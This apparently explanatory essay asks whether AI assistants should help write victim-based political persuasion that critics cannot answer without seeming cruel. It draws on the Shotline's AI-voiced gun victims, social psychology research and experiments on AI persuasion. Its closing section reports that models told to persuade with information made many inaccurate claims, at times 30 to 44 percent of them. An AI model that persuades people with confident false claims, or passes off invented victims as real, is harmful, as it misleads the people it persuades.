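# Should AI assistants help write persuasion that is socially impossible to rebut?

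## What makes a message socially impossible to rebut?

A socially unrebuttable message is one whose form makes open disagreement look cruel, whatever the merits of its claim. Grieving parents, wounded soldiers and survivors of crime have long spoken for political causes, and their opponents have complained that nobody can answer them without seeming heartless. AI has added the simulated victim, an AI-made voice, image, video or first-person text presented as coming from someone who suffered harm, whether that person is real or invented. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude also make it easy for anyone to draft the words for a living or simulated speaker, so the companies that build these assistants have to decide how they should respond to such requests.

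The Shotline, an American campaign for stricter gun laws, called lawmakers using simulated voices of gun violence victims. Change the Ref and March For Our Lives opened its website on 14 February 2024, six years to the day after a 19-year-old with an AR-15 rifle killed 17 people at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School in Parkland, Florida. Manuel and Patricia Oliver, whose son Joaquin died there, founded Change the Ref, and students from the school founded March For Our Lives. March For Our Lives' launch release, *Voices lost to gun violence return to call lawmakers with their stories*, credits the advertising agency MullenLowe as a partner, and Northeastern Global News' *Shooting victims are ‘calling’ members of Congress* (2024) names ElevenLabs, a company that makes synthetic speech from recordings, as another.

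The site opened with six voices. Joaquin Oliver was 17 when he died. Uziyah "Uzi" Garcia, ten, was one of the 21 people a gunman killed at a school in Uvalde, Texas, in 2022. Akilah Dasilva, 23, was shot dead at a Waffle House, and Jaycee Webster, 20, in his own home. Ethan Song, 15, died by accident while he and a friend played with the friend's father's pistol. Mike Baughan, 30, killed himself with a gun he had bought in 15 minutes. The families found old videos and posts for the recordings and worked on the scripts with the organisers, according to The Day's *Teen was killed six years ago* (2024).

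To send a call, a visitor played a recording, typed in a zip code, chose up to three offices (the local representative and the state's two senators) and pressed a button. KSL's *These 6 young people died by gun violence* reported that the calls went to office landlines. The site's counter stood at 6,558 by four o'clock on the first afternoon, and Manuel Oliver told Democracy Now! within days that it was close to 40,000. It had passed 119,000 by 22 March, and Glimpse from the Globe's *AI is Resurrecting School Shooting Victims in Calls to Congress* gives a figure of 170,547 by 28 October. These figures count the calls sent, not how many were heard. A Capitol Hill intern who picked up one of Uzi Garcia's calls writes in the Glimpse from the Globe article that offices ignore automated messages.

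Joaquin's parents went further the next year with an animated avatar of him, which they had made from a photograph and from things he had written, said and posted. The former CNN correspondent Jim Acosta broadcast an interview with the avatar on 4 August 2025, which would have been Joaquin's 25th birthday. Semafor reported that the conversation lasted five minutes and included basketball and Star Wars. When Acosta asked for a solution to gun violence, the avatar recommended "a mix of stronger gun control laws, mental health support and community engagement".

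A journalist at the magazine Reason called the interview "insane and evil", according to The Independent's *Jim Acosta says he was ‘honored’ to interview AI Parkland victim*. TheWrap's *Jim Acosta’s Interview With AI Parkland Shooting Victim Torched* quoted a user of the social network Bluesky who accused Acosta of running a "grotesque puppet show". Manuel Oliver responded in a video, which Mediaite's *Dad Hits Back At Critics Slamming Jim Acosta Talk* transcribed. He said that the interview had been the parents' idea, and that the real problem was not the AI but that somebody had shot his son. He added that anyone who did not see it that way was "part of the problem".

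Taken literally, Oliver's sentence condemns almost nobody, because hardly anyone had claimed that the shooting was not the problem. But most listeners will hear it as condemning everyone who disliked the interview, so a critic who wants to object again must first deny being indifferent to a murdered boy.

### The parts of the message

Both cases combine a speaker whose suffering gives moral standing, a policy claim tied to that suffering, and a form that makes answering the claim look like attacking the speaker. A message needs all three to be socially impossible to rebut. An actor who reads out the case for a gun law has no special standing, and a father who only mourns makes no claim that anyone would want to rebut. A mother who tells a committee how her son died, explains which clause of a bill would have helped, and then takes questions has both standing and a claim, but her listeners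 can disagree without seeming to attack her.

Well before AI could imitate anyone, people described how a speaker's grief could make a message hard to rebut. In 2006 the conservative writer Ann Coulter attacked four women who had lost their husbands on 11 September 2001 and who criticised the government's failures before the attacks. She complained, in remarks quoted in Liberty's *Money And Meanness*, that her opponents put up spokespeople whom she could not answer without questioning their grief. An admirer of Coulter's recalled a similar discomfort in The American Spectator's *Doubting Coulter — At First*, writing that questioning grieving people felt like "an attack not on their politics but their personhood". Coulter's attack caused an outcry, which ABC News covered in *Coulter Fires Up the Media With Criticism of 9/11 Widows*. But she had also written that the widows were enjoying their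 husbands' deaths, so the episode is poor evidence of how people would have reacted to a civil answer.

Joaquin Oliver's Shotline message is short enough to analyze line by line from the point of view of a member of Congress who opposes new gun laws.

| Line in the message | What the member could answer | What the answer costs |
|---|---|---|
| He was a senior at Parkland, where a gunman murdered students and teachers | Nothing; it is true | – |
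| "you don't care. You never did." | "I do care." | No offence, but the member cannot prove it |
| "you've done nothing, not a thing" | Congress passed a gun law in 2022 | Little, for a member who voted for that law |
| "My body was destroyed by a weapon of war." | An AR-15 is a civilian semi-automatic rifle | A great deal: the member is haggling over the name of the thing that killed him |
| "my parents used AI to re-create my voice" | "So this is not Joaquin." | The script has already admitted it, and the objection now falls on the parents |
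| "How many dead voices will you hear before you finally listen?" | "I have listened, and I disagree." | High, because the question treats listening and agreeing as the same thing |
| "Every day, your inaction creates more voices." | "Which law would have stopped this shooting?" | Higher still: the member is telling two parents that the law they want might not have saved their son |
| "we'll find somebody who will" | "That is what elections are for." | None |

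The member can safely answer the accusation of idleness and the warning about elections, but neither matters much to whether the country should change its gun laws. The claim that inaction causes deaths does matter, and it is the riskiest to dispute. The message also names no bill, so the member has no proposal to discuss. In *When AI can resurrect the dead*, Nover noticed this omission across the campaign. Ethan Song's message comes closer to a proposal because it calls for laws on unsecured guns, and his parents had campaigned for years for a particular federal bill on safe storage. An opponent could ask how that bill would treat the gun owner in Ethan's case, who had fitted gun locks but left the key in the same box.

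Uzi Garcia's message is much gentler than Joaquin's but may be harder to answer. It opens with video games, jokes and a trampoline, and it never accuses the listener of not caring, so a lawmaker can't complain that it is unfair. A lawmaker could correct its statement that "Nothing has changed" since the Uvalde shooting, because Congress passed its first gun-control law in decades that same year, but that would mean correcting a dead ten-year-old.

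AmmoLand's *Gun-Banners New ‘Shotline’ Resorts to Ghoulish AI Voices of ‘the Dead’* (2024), from a gun-rights site, took the social risk of challenging the organisers to name the laws that would have saved Jaycee Webster. The challenge was fair, since the Shotline had claimed that more effective laws could have saved him. The article briefly expresses sympathy for bereaved parents, but it also berates Manuel Oliver as an immigrant who wants to impose tyranny on the country that took him in, and it brings up Webster's marijuana dealing. A reader who already suspected that opponents of gun control were heartless would have come away more convinced of it, probably without noticing the question about laws.

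### How it differs from its neighbours

A sound argument can also be hard to answer, but because of its content. One way to tell whether the content or the speaker is preventing a reply is to imagine the same claim coming from someone neutral. Suppose a civil servant writes in a memo that owners should have to lock up their guns in homes with children. If opponents still have no good reply, the argument is strong, but if they immediately ask about enforcement and self-defence, they had been keeping quiet because of the original speaker.

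People can question an ordinary emotional appeal without social penalty. In *The Place of Emotion in Argument*, Walton opposes the habit of dismissing appeals to pity or fear as fallacies and urges readers to judge each on its merits. Some are reasonable though not conclusive, some are weak and open to critical questioning, and some are fallacious. A socially unrebuttable message could be any of these. It differs from an ordinary appeal because people are penalized socially for questioning it, which can happen even when the argument is reasonable.

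Such a message can be true, but its form also protects lies well. In 1990 a crying fifteen-year-old Kuwaiti told members of Congress that Iraqi soldiers had pulled babies out of hospital incubators and left them to die. Later investigations found no basis for the story, which was part of a public relations campaign for war. Campaigns can also use a person's real grief to spread a false claim, and they don't need AI to do it. Contreras (2026), in *Campaigns drag grieving families into midterm attack ads*, reported that grieving families appeared in attack ads again before the 2026 midterm elections. Childress (2026), in *Grieving father claims Republicans 'swindled' him into bogus attack ad*, described the case of Ronald Hayes, whose son was murdered in 2024. Hayes says that a Republican political action committee led him to expect an ad against gun violence. Instead, it used him in an ad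 against Roy Cooper, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in North Carolina, which falsely implied that Cooper had released the killer from prison early. Cooper could correct the record, but only by contradicting what viewers took to be a bereaved father's testimony.

The Shotline, by contrast, discloses in its messages that AI made the voices, and the deaths they describe are real. Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, said in Michigan Public's *Gun violence killed them* that its makers were clearly not trying to deceive anyone. That seems right, but while a label corrects a false belief about who is speaking, it doesn't help a lawmaker who knows that the voice is synthetic and still cannot think of a decent way to say no. Even listeners who know about the AI can slip into treating the victim as present. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a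 supporter of the campaign, said of gun-reform proposals that "Ethan is speaking for them", in a POLITICO report that RNA News carried.

Onlookers impose the penalty for rebutting these messages, and defiance makes it worse. The messages do resemble threats, since they warn of defeat at the polls and the organisers talked of wanting to "force" lawmakers to take a stance. But a threat works through what the speaker will do to the listener, and a politician who defies one can look brave.

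How socially difficult it is to rebut a message depends on who is answering and who is watching. A columnist writing for gun owners risks little, but a member of Congress risks more when Patricia Oliver is standing outside the office door, playing her son's voice from her phone, as she did on the day of the launch. Some people still answered in public. Representative Tim Burchett, a Tennessee Republican, condemned the calls as "fraudulent" and told constituents to speak for themselves. James Alan Fox, a criminologist at Northeastern University, expressed sympathy for the parents but said that the synthetic voice distracted from the message and that they would do better to use their own voices.

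These objections, like those to the Acosta interview, are mostly about the technology or the host. None of the hostile posts that TheWrap and The Daily Dot's *Profoundly gross* collected disputes the avatar's views on guns, and one critic adds, "I can't really blame the parents". The Spectator's *Jim Acosta’s AI interview is a Black Mirror monster* argues that people hated the interview for its strangeness, not its politics. This may be partly because the avatar's bland policy answer gave critics little to argue with. But the pattern also suggests that a simulated victim is in one respect easier to oppose than a living one, because critics can attack the machine and leave the family alone. Manuel Oliver's reply tried to prevent critics from separating the two. Semafor also reported that he planned for the avatar to join onstage debates about gun violence, where an opponent would have to argue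 with it directly.

### Five test requests

A person who wants a message of this kind might bring an AI assistant any of these requests.

1. The parent's speech. A bereaved parent wants help with a speech that the parent will give.
2. The labelled replica. The parent wants a first-person script for an AI replica of the dead child, with a label that tells the audience what it is.
3. The labelled invention. A group wants the story of an invented victim, told in the first person and labelled as fiction.
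4. The passed-off victim. A group wants an invented victim too, but means to present the victim as real.
5. The engineered campaign. A political consultant wants hundreds of messages on a ballot measure, designed so that opponents look heartless if they answer.

Only the request to pass someone off as a victim requires a lie. The engineered campaign could consist entirely of true stories from real people. It is also the only request where the person asking says the purpose is the effect on opponents. A grieving parent may silence people without wanting to.

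## Why do people stay silent when they disagree with a victim?

A lawmaker who drops her objection to a gun law after hearing a dead child's recording may have changed her mind, or she may still object and have decided not to say so. Social psychologists call going along in public "compliance" and coming to believe privately "acceptance." A message that is socially impossible to rebut can produce compliance without acceptance.

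Herbert Kelman, a social psychologist at Harvard, began distinguishing public conformity from private changes of opinion in the early 1950s. In *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, Kelman (2006) describes his doctoral experiment, in which seventh-grade pupils received a message about comic books that contradicted their opinions and then wrote essays giving their views. Kelman pressed some pupils hard to side with the message, using instructions and an attractive, assured reward, and left the others much freer. The pupils under pressure conformed more in their essays, but questionnaires showed that the freer pupils had changed their minds more.

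In 1958 Herbert Kelman published an experiment on what sustains compliance. Black college freshmen listened to a taped interview about the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling on school segregation. Depending on the tape, the speaker seemed to control rewards and punishments, to be attractive, to be credible, or to be none of these. The students then filled in three questionnaires, one of them under the speaker's surveillance. Students who had heard the speaker with power over rewards and punishments showed changed attitudes only on the questionnaire under surveillance, while those who had heard the credible speaker showed them on all three.

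If a lawmaker stays quiet because she is afraid of looking cruel, she would probably stay quiet while Patricia Oliver is standing at her office door, but not once nobody can see. But Congress usually votes on the record, so a campaign could in principle get its law passed without persuading the lawmakers who vote for it.

### Fear of the audience

Unlike Kelman's powerful speaker, who could punish the students himself, a bereaved parent usually can't punish anyone, so the penalty for objecting comes from the rest of the audience. In 1974, the German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann described how an audience can produce silence without anyone intending it, a process she called the spiral of silence. People fear isolation, so they watch which opinions seem to be winning, and those who feel outnumbered go quiet. Their silence makes their view look rarer than it is, which leads more of them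 to go quiet.

Matthes and colleagues (2018), in *The "Spiral of Silence" Revisited*, pooled 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants and found a small correlation (r = .10) between how much support people think their opinion has and whether they express it. The two share 1 percent of their variation. The correlation was largest, at .34 (about 12 percent), when people talked to family, friends or neighbours about issues that touched their own lives. It was no weaker online than offline. Spiral of silence theory also claims that silence grows over time. Matthes tested this in *Observing the "spiral" in the spiral of silence* by following the same people through three waves of questions about unemployment, and found support for it.

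These studies measure whether people feel outnumbered, but someone who knows that most of the room agrees with her may still not want to be the one to contradict a grieving mother. Gearhart and a colleague came closer to that situation in an online experiment that presented 760 people with an imagined scenario, friendly or hostile, about the bullying of gay people. A general willingness to self-censor predicted how people would respond, while the national climate of opinion predicted it only to some extent. People who thought the issue was important were more willing to speak.

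People can also hide disagreement by pretending to agree. A council member who dislikes a bill may praise it in front of the family it is named after. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, and Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes his definition: "the selection of a public preference that differs from one's private preference". The private preference is what the person would express without social pressure. In the Hidden Brain podcast episode *A Conspiracy of Silence*, Kuran described Turkey's ban on state agencies hiring women who wore headscarves. People could see resentment building but did not speak up, because others would have taken an objection to the ban as an objection to modernisation itself. An opponent of a gun law faces similar pressure in front of Joaquin Oliver's parents.

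Braghieri (2024), in *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*, tested preference falsification on college students and found that they reported different views on sensitive political subjects in public than in private. The prospect of an audience was enough to cause this difference, even with no victim present. According to Orlando's *Political Opinions Under Pressure*, a summary from Braghieri's university, the public statements were 30 to 50 percent less informative than the private ones.

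### What a victim adds

Some people stay quiet out of kindness. In *Lying because we care*, Lupoli, Jampol and Oveis (2017) asked participants for feedback on a badly written essay. The researchers led some of them to feel compassion for the writer, and those participants gave inflated praise, partly because they cared more about sparing the writer's feelings. Lupoli told PsyPost that compassion might make people more honest when the truth would help the other person far more than the lie. This might apply to a fatal drafting error in a parent's bill, but probably not to a parent's use of the wrong name for a rifle.

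People also tend to see victims as better people, which makes it riskier to appear to be against them. *Virtuous victims* (Jordan and Kouchaki, 2021) reports 17 experiments with 9,676 participants in total, nearly all recruited online. In the scenario used most, a student called Sarah has classmates over to study, and one of them, Gabrielle, looks something up on Sarah's iPad. Half the participants read only this. The other half also read that Gabrielle later broke in and stole the iPad. Everyone rated how moral and how trustworthy Sarah was, on scales from 1 to 9. Sarah behaved identically in both versions, but participants who read about the theft rated her about half a point higher on each scale.

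Across six scenarios, the average difference was also about half a point. It was a full point for a woman raped by an acquaintance, but was not statistically significant for a woman whose partner kept making advances after she had asked him to stop. A man whom a classmate berated at a party for owning a gun also gained half a point, so the effect extends to victims whom gun-control campaigners would not choose.

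Jordan and Kouchaki attribute the effect to incentives. People often gain from helping victims and punishing wrongdoers, or from getting others to do so, and thinking well of the victim motivates them. In one experiment, participants judged that helping Sarah after the theft would look better than helping her when nothing had happened, by about three quarters of a point. Helping her after an earthquake had destroyed the iPad did not have this advantage. If siding with a wronged person earns approval, siding against her in public presumably loses some, though the experiments did not test whether anyone would hold back an objection.

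Another of their experiments bears on political opponents. Participants imagined working at an advertising agency where staff brainstorm in teams, and read about a manager who took credit for an employee's idea. Those who imagined having been vocal critics of the brainstorming system rated the employee as more moral when the manager had stolen her idea. Those who imagined having publicly defended the system did not, although a follow-up with new participants found that such defenders still saw her as a victim. A lawmaker with a long record of opposing gun control may likewise feel no special admiration for a victim who supports it. But voters may well feel that admiration, and they can punish the lawmaker.

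The effect has limits that matter for simulated victims. Most of the scenarios had a neutral narrator. When the victim told the story in the first person, as the Shotline's voices do, the effect held for the stolen idea but not for the stolen iPad, perhaps because readers had more room to doubt Sarah's account. Victims of accidents got no moral credit, but the most serious loss in those accidents was an iPad, so the finding may not apply to Ethan Song's message. Participants who rated victims as more moral also didn't expect them to behave any better, so they may not be more inclined to believe what a victim says about a bill.

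### A room of 100 people

Small changes in the pressure on each person can greatly change what people in a group say. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, showed this with an imaginary crowd of 100. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must riot before that person joins. If the thresholds run from 0 to 99, one person at each, the person at 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person at 1, and eventually everybody riots. If the person at 1 has a threshold of 2 instead, only the first person riots.

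The same arithmetic applies to objecting. Suppose 100 people hear a speaker ask for a new law and 60 of them disagree. Each of the 60 will object only after a certain number of others have, and these thresholds run from 0 to 59, with one person at each. The person at 0 objects first, then the person at 1, and so on until all 60 have spoken.

Now suppose the speaker is a grieving father, and his grief makes everyone slightly more reluctant to disagree aloud, so that each threshold rises by one. The thresholds now run from 1 to 60, so nobody is willing to go first and nobody speaks. All 60 still disagree, but an observer would conclude that the people in the room support the law.

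F(n) is the number of people whose threshold is n or lower. If n people have objected so far, F(n) will have objected after the next step. With the original thresholds, F(n) = n + 1 until all 60 people have objected, so each step adds one person. With the raised thresholds, F(n) = n, so nobody else joins however many people have objected, and the count stays at its starting value of zero.

One outspoken person can change this, but how much depends on who it is.

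| Who objects regardless of the others, once thresholds have risen | How many people speak |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 |
| A newcomer from outside the 60 | 61, the newcomer included |
| The boldest of the 60, whose threshold was 1 | 1 |
| The person whose threshold was 30 | 30 |
| The most timid, whose threshold was 60 | 60 |

The newcomer gives everyone the one companion they were missing. But when the boldest of the 60 speaks up, nobody is left who needs only one other person to speak first, and the next person won't speak until two others have. The most timid person leaves no gap, because nobody was waiting for them to speak.

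The example assumes that everyone can see who has objected, that each objection counts the same, that people either object or don't, and that thresholds stay fixed during the meeting. These assumptions don't hold in real groups. Granovetter considered a crowd in which people give a friend's behaviour twice the weight of a stranger's. If 48 people out of 100 have joined in, someone with a threshold of 50 percent stays out. But if that person has 20 friends in the crowd and 15 of them have joined, the weighted share is 63 out of 120, or 52.5 percent, and the person joins too.

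The even spacing of the thresholds is also unusually fragile, since chance alone can upset it. Granovetter calculated that if crowds of 100 form at random from a large population with evenly spread thresholds, more than half will have either no rioters or exactly one. Two hearings in the same town could therefore go quite differently even if the townspeople held the same views at both. The assumption that grief raises each threshold by one does not come from any experiment. The example does show, however, that silence is weak evidence of agreement.

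Hidden disagreement can also come out all at once. *Now out of Never* (Kuran, 1991) explains in this way why Eastern Europe's 1989 revolutions surprised even the people who took part. They had hidden their dislike of their governments, which made those governments look invincible. Once enough people lost their fear, open opposition could grow very quickly.

### When pressure produces backlash

Pressure can also make people resist. In 1966, the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that people who sense a threat to their freedom to choose or think want to restore it. He called this state reactance. Dillard and Shen (2005) studied it in *On the Nature of Reactance and Its Role in Persuasive Health Communication*, using forceful and mild messages about flossing and drinking. The forceful wording made students feel more strongly that someone was trying to restrict their freedom. Those who felt this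 were angrier and listed more objections to the message, and the researchers found the anger and objections so closely linked that they were best treated as one reaction.

Nobody in those messages had suffered anything, and sympathy for a victim may soften the anger. Whether it does, and whether guilt changes people's opinions, are questions about attitude change. But the studies suggest that wording matters, so Joaquin Oliver's accusing message is likely to provoke more reactance than Uzi Garcia's gentle one, even though both are hard to answer aloud.

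Someone who feels reactance, the urge to resist pressure, can still say nothing at a hearing and go home angrier and more opposed. Kelman's comic-book experiment fits this pattern, since the pupils under more pressure conformed more but changed their minds less. However, he did not measure anger, and the pupils under less pressure may have changed their minds more because they persuaded themselves while writing.

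Whether people voice disagreement depends a good deal on who can see them. In an experiment in Fiorin's doctoral dissertation, participants could earn a bonus by authorising a donation to an anti-immigration organisation. They were less likely to accept if they expected the surveyor to see their choice than if they expected to stay anonymous. This gap disappeared when participants came to think that Donald Trump was more popular, either because the researchers told them so or because he had just won the 2016 election. In a second experiment, people judged someone less harshly for publicly expressing a view they disliked if most people around that person shared it, so having allies reduces the actual penalty for speaking as well as the fear of it.

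People stay silent even in front of small audiences. Matthes and colleagues found the strongest silencing among family, friends and neighbours, who know the speaker and will remember what was said. The pressure also exists online. Backlash is more likely to come from people who care a great deal about the issue, who can hide their names, or who are talking to their own side, as AmmoLand's writer was.

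In a ballot measure campaign, messages that make opponents look heartless may keep them quiet at public meetings and even with their neighbours, but those opponents will still vote in secret. The campaign and its consultant could mistake their silence for support until the votes come in.

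## Does an emotional appeal from a victim change minds?

A campaign that keeps its opponents quiet at public meetings still has to win over people who vote in private. Victims' stories can help with that, though probably less than campaigners hope. In experiments, stories usually shift opinions modestly, and plain information often shifts them as much or more. Stories seem more effective at earning respect for the speaker, and possibly at getting people to act.

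### Absorption in a story

In 2000, the psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock published the best-known account of how stories persuade. They used "transportation" to mean absorption in a story, when readers picture the events, feel for the characters and lose track of their surroundings. In their main experiments, students read about a little girl whom a psychiatric patient stabs to death in a shopping mall, then rated how absorbed they had been and answered questions about their beliefs. The more absorbed students agreed more with ideas that the story implied but never argued for, such as the need for closer supervision of psychiatric patients. They also thought better of the sympathetic characters and noticed fewer false notes in the text.

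This could have happened because people who already fear psychiatric patients find such a story more gripping. So Green and Brock also tried to change how absorbed people were by giving them different reading instructions. When readers were less absorbed, they agreed less with the story's implied beliefs.

Green and Brock told some readers that the story was true and others that it was fiction, and this made little difference to how absorbed they were or what they believed. So in the test request where the victim is invented and labelled as such, the group isn't deceiving anyone, but readers may be just as persuaded as if the victim were real.

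Michael Slater and Donna Rouner proposed in 2002 that absorbed readers are easier to persuade because they do less counterarguing, or forming objections as they read. Objecting takes attention away from the story and spoils the experience. A lawmaker who starts thinking about the federal gun law of 2022 while Uzi Garcia recalls his trampoline stops listening to Uzi. Slater and Rouner also expected stories to lose this advantage when the persuasive purpose is obvious. If they are right, Joaquin Oliver's message loses some of it, because he addresses the listener directly and spends much of his time accusing.

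When listeners don't object, a speaker may not be able to tell whether they are hiding an objection out of fear or are too absorbed to have formed one yet. Absorbed listeners may still think of one later.

In a 2016 meta-analysis of experiments, Kurt Braddock and James Dillard found that people who had read, heard or watched a story held attitudes closer to its message than people who had not. The average correlation was .19, which means the story accounted for about 4 percent of the variation in attitudes. That is a respectable effect for a single message, but the comparison group received no story, and a campaign has to choose between a story and another kind of message. Simon Zebregs and colleagues compared stories with statistics in a 2015 meta-analysis and found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on what people said they intended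 to do.

### One named child

Charities have long assumed that donors respond more to one named child than to statistics about millions of people. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) tested this in *Sympathy and callousness*. They paid people at a university in Pennsylvania five dollars to fill in a survey about technology, then gave each person an envelope and a letter from the charity Save the Children. One version of the letter gave statistics on hunger in four African countries. The other had a photograph and short description of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali. People decided in private how much of their five dollars to put in the envelope.

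In the first experiment, the researchers gave half of the 121 participants a short lesson beforehand, explaining that people react more strongly to specific individuals than to statistics. Among those who didn't get the lesson, people who read about Rokia gave an average of $2.83 and people who read the statistics gave $1.17. The lesson reduced donations to Rokia to about the level of donations to the statistical victims, which didn't rise.

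A third experiment, with 159 people, dropped the lesson and added a letter that contained both Rokia's story and the statistics. Her story alone raised $2.38 and the statistics alone $1.14, but the two together raised $1.43. In a fourth experiment, people who first did some arithmetic gave less to Rokia than people who first described their feelings about words such as "baby". Which exercise people did made no difference to donations for the statistical victims.

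Small and colleagues concluded that careful thought weakens sympathy for one person without creating any for large numbers of people. Their evidence about sympathy itself is more limited. In the first experiment, people who read about Rokia did not report significantly stronger feelings than people who read the statistics. But the feelings of those who read about Rokia correlated more strongly with how much they gave (.55, compared with .33 to .39 in the other groups).

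If these results held up, opponents could answer a victim's appeal by citing statistics. A lawmaker could respond to Uzi's message by pointing out how few gun deaths happen in school shootings. This might make the message less persuasive to people at home, but it would still sound heartless at a hearing.

The results have not held up well, though. *The identifiable victim effect* (Lee and Feeley, 2016) combined 41 studies and found an average correlation of .05, which means that naming a victim, rather than presenting an anonymous or statistical one, explained about a quarter of 1 percent of the variation in how much people helped. The effect appeared mainly under particular conditions, such as when the appeal showed a photograph of a single child in poverty who was not to blame. Rokia fits that description. The victims in the Shotline calls fit parts of it, but they are asking for a law,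 and none of these conditions involves a political demand that half the audience opposes.

*Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (Maier, Wong and Feldman, 2024) then repeated the Rokia experiments and found no effect. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists the attempt as failed. It puts the share of variation explained by naming the victim at zero, with an upper limit of 0.3 percent, compared with about 6 percent in the first of the original experiments. A separate replication of a related Kogut and Ritov experiment, with 2,003 Americans online, also found people no more willing to give to a single identified victim than to an unidentified one.

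The original experiments had only about 30 to 50 people in each group, and small samples often exaggerate effects. Naming a victim probably adds little on average, though it may still matter for some causes and some photographs.

### Guilt can backfire

Joaquin's voice tells members of Congress, "You don't care. You never did." The line is meant to make them feel guilty. Guilt can motivate people to make amends, but a more accusing appeal is not reliably more persuasive.

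The persuasion researcher Daniel O'Keefe reviewed the experiments on guilt appeals in 2000 and found that more explicit appeals aroused more guilt than milder ones but persuaded people less. One explanation is that blunt appeals also arouse anger and resentment. The marketing researchers Robin Coulter and Mary Beth Pinto had found signs of this in 1995, when they showed working mothers advertisements with guilt appeals of varying strength. The moderate advertisements produced the most guilt, and the strongest produced more anger. The two sets of findings differ on whether the harshest appeals make people feel guilty, but both indicate that those appeals persuade poorly.

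*When Guilt Works*, a 2023 meta-analysis by Wei Peng and colleagues, found that guilt appeals had a small positive effect on average. A campaigner could reasonably conclude that a little guilt helps and that a message should not spell out the accusation.

Guilt also requires the listener to accept some responsibility. A lawmaker who suspects she should have voted for a gun law may feel guilty when a dead teenager says her inaction creates more victims. But if a lawmaker believes the law would have saved nobody, she has nothing to feel guilty about and will hear a false accusation from someone she cannot contradict. The campaign most needs to persuade this second lawmaker, who is also the most likely to feel reactance.

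### Respect is different from agreement

The strongest evidence in favour of victims telling their stories concerns respect between political opponents rather than changed minds. In 15 studies published in 2021, Emily Kubin and three colleagues found that people respected an opponent more for sharing personal experiences than for presenting facts, especially when the experiences involved harm and were relevant to the issue. Most people expect facts to earn more respect. The studies included survey experiments, face-to-face conversations about guns, and comments under YouTube videos about abortion.

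Their explanation was that harm makes an opponent's position look rational. People can dispute a statistic or suspect the other side of cherry-picking it, but almost everyone understands why someone who has been hurt would want to prevent it from happening again. A supporter of strict gun laws might hear a woman describe how she fought off an intruder and decide that it makes sense for her to want a pistol, but still vote for the strict law.

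An emotional appeal from a victim can make opponents respect the speaker more without bringing them any closer to agreement. A researcher may find a large effect when asking "Is this person reasonable?" and none when asking "Should Congress pass the bill?" Respect without agreement has some value in a democracy, even if it may disappoint the persuader, because people who think their opponents are reasonable have more reason to talk to them and less reason to fear losing to them.

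This suggests that a bereaved father speaking to gun owners may do better to open with what happened to his son than with national statistics, at least if he wants them to see why he holds his view. This doesn't mean the gun owners will find him easier to answer. Respecting him more could make them more willing to discuss the bill or more reluctant to contradict him, and Kubin and her colleagues did not measure which.

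The finding is also weak evidence about simulated victims, because the speakers in these studies were people describing their own experiences, which an AI replica doesn't have.

### What works when AI does the persuading

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion so far. In them, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 AI models, which tried to persuade them of an assigned position. There were 707 positions, from both left and right. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

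In each conversation, the researchers gave the model one of eight instructions, chosen at random. The most basic, "Be as persuasive as you can", moved opinion by an average of 8.34 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The others each specified a technique, such as moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's values, or deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's experiences before making a case. The study's supplement gives the results for each technique.

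| Instruction to the model | Points gained or lost against the basic instruction, all studies | Checkable claims per conversation, third study |
|---|---|---|
| Information | +2.29 | 21.8 |
| A mixture of techniques | +1.37 | 12.4 |
| Debate | +1.26 | 12.8 |
| Social norms | +0.04 | 12.0 |
| Storytelling | −0.02 | 6.9 |
| Moral reframing | −0.78 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | −1.53 | 2.4 |
| Basic instruction | – | 4.3 |

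Storytelling moved people by about eight points, but this was no better than letting the model choose its own approach, while an instruction to supply facts and evidence raised the effect by 27 percent. Hackenburg and colleagues found that each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. In the third study, the debate and social norms instructions produced nearly the same number of claims, yet debate was 1.16 points more persuasive than the basic instruction and social norms was 0.91 points less.

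The facts were often wrong, and models apparently became less accurate as they used more of them. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 78 percent of the time under the other instructions, but only 62 percent when told to use information. With GPT-4.5, accuracy fell from 70 to 56 percent in one study and from 82 to 72 percent in another. The errors do not seem to have been what persuaded people, since a Llama model told to make things up became less accurate but no more persuasive.

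Combining the most effective model, training and instruction would have moved opinion by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. About 30 percent of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate. People concerned about political persuasion by AI should therefore worry at least as much about many dubious statistics stated confidently as about a heartbreaking story, although an opponent can check the statistics without looking cruel.

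Most of the test requests are for a speech or a script, not a conversation. In the same study, some participants read a 200-word message written by GPT-4o. It moved them by about 6 points, compared with nearly 9 for a conversation. A month later the difference had almost disappeared, with 3.0 points remaining from the message and 3.2 from the conversation. So a written appeal may have about as much lasting effect as a conversation, even though its initial effect is smaller.

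Telling a model to use information does not always make it more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 participants on the minimum wage and on college tuition for illegal immigrants. In the first, the same information instruction gave no overall advantage over a plain request to persuade. It helped some models slightly but made GPT-4.1 markedly less persuasive, raising the share of people who took its side by about 13 percentage points instead of 17. On immigration, the models still persuaded more people than a human campaign video did, with a rise of about 20 points compared with 14.

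Opinions about candidates may be harder to shift than opinions about policies. In an experiment described in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025), about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. AI is still a strong persuader by human standards. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tested it against elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, and examined whether its advantage comes from how much information it can deliver.

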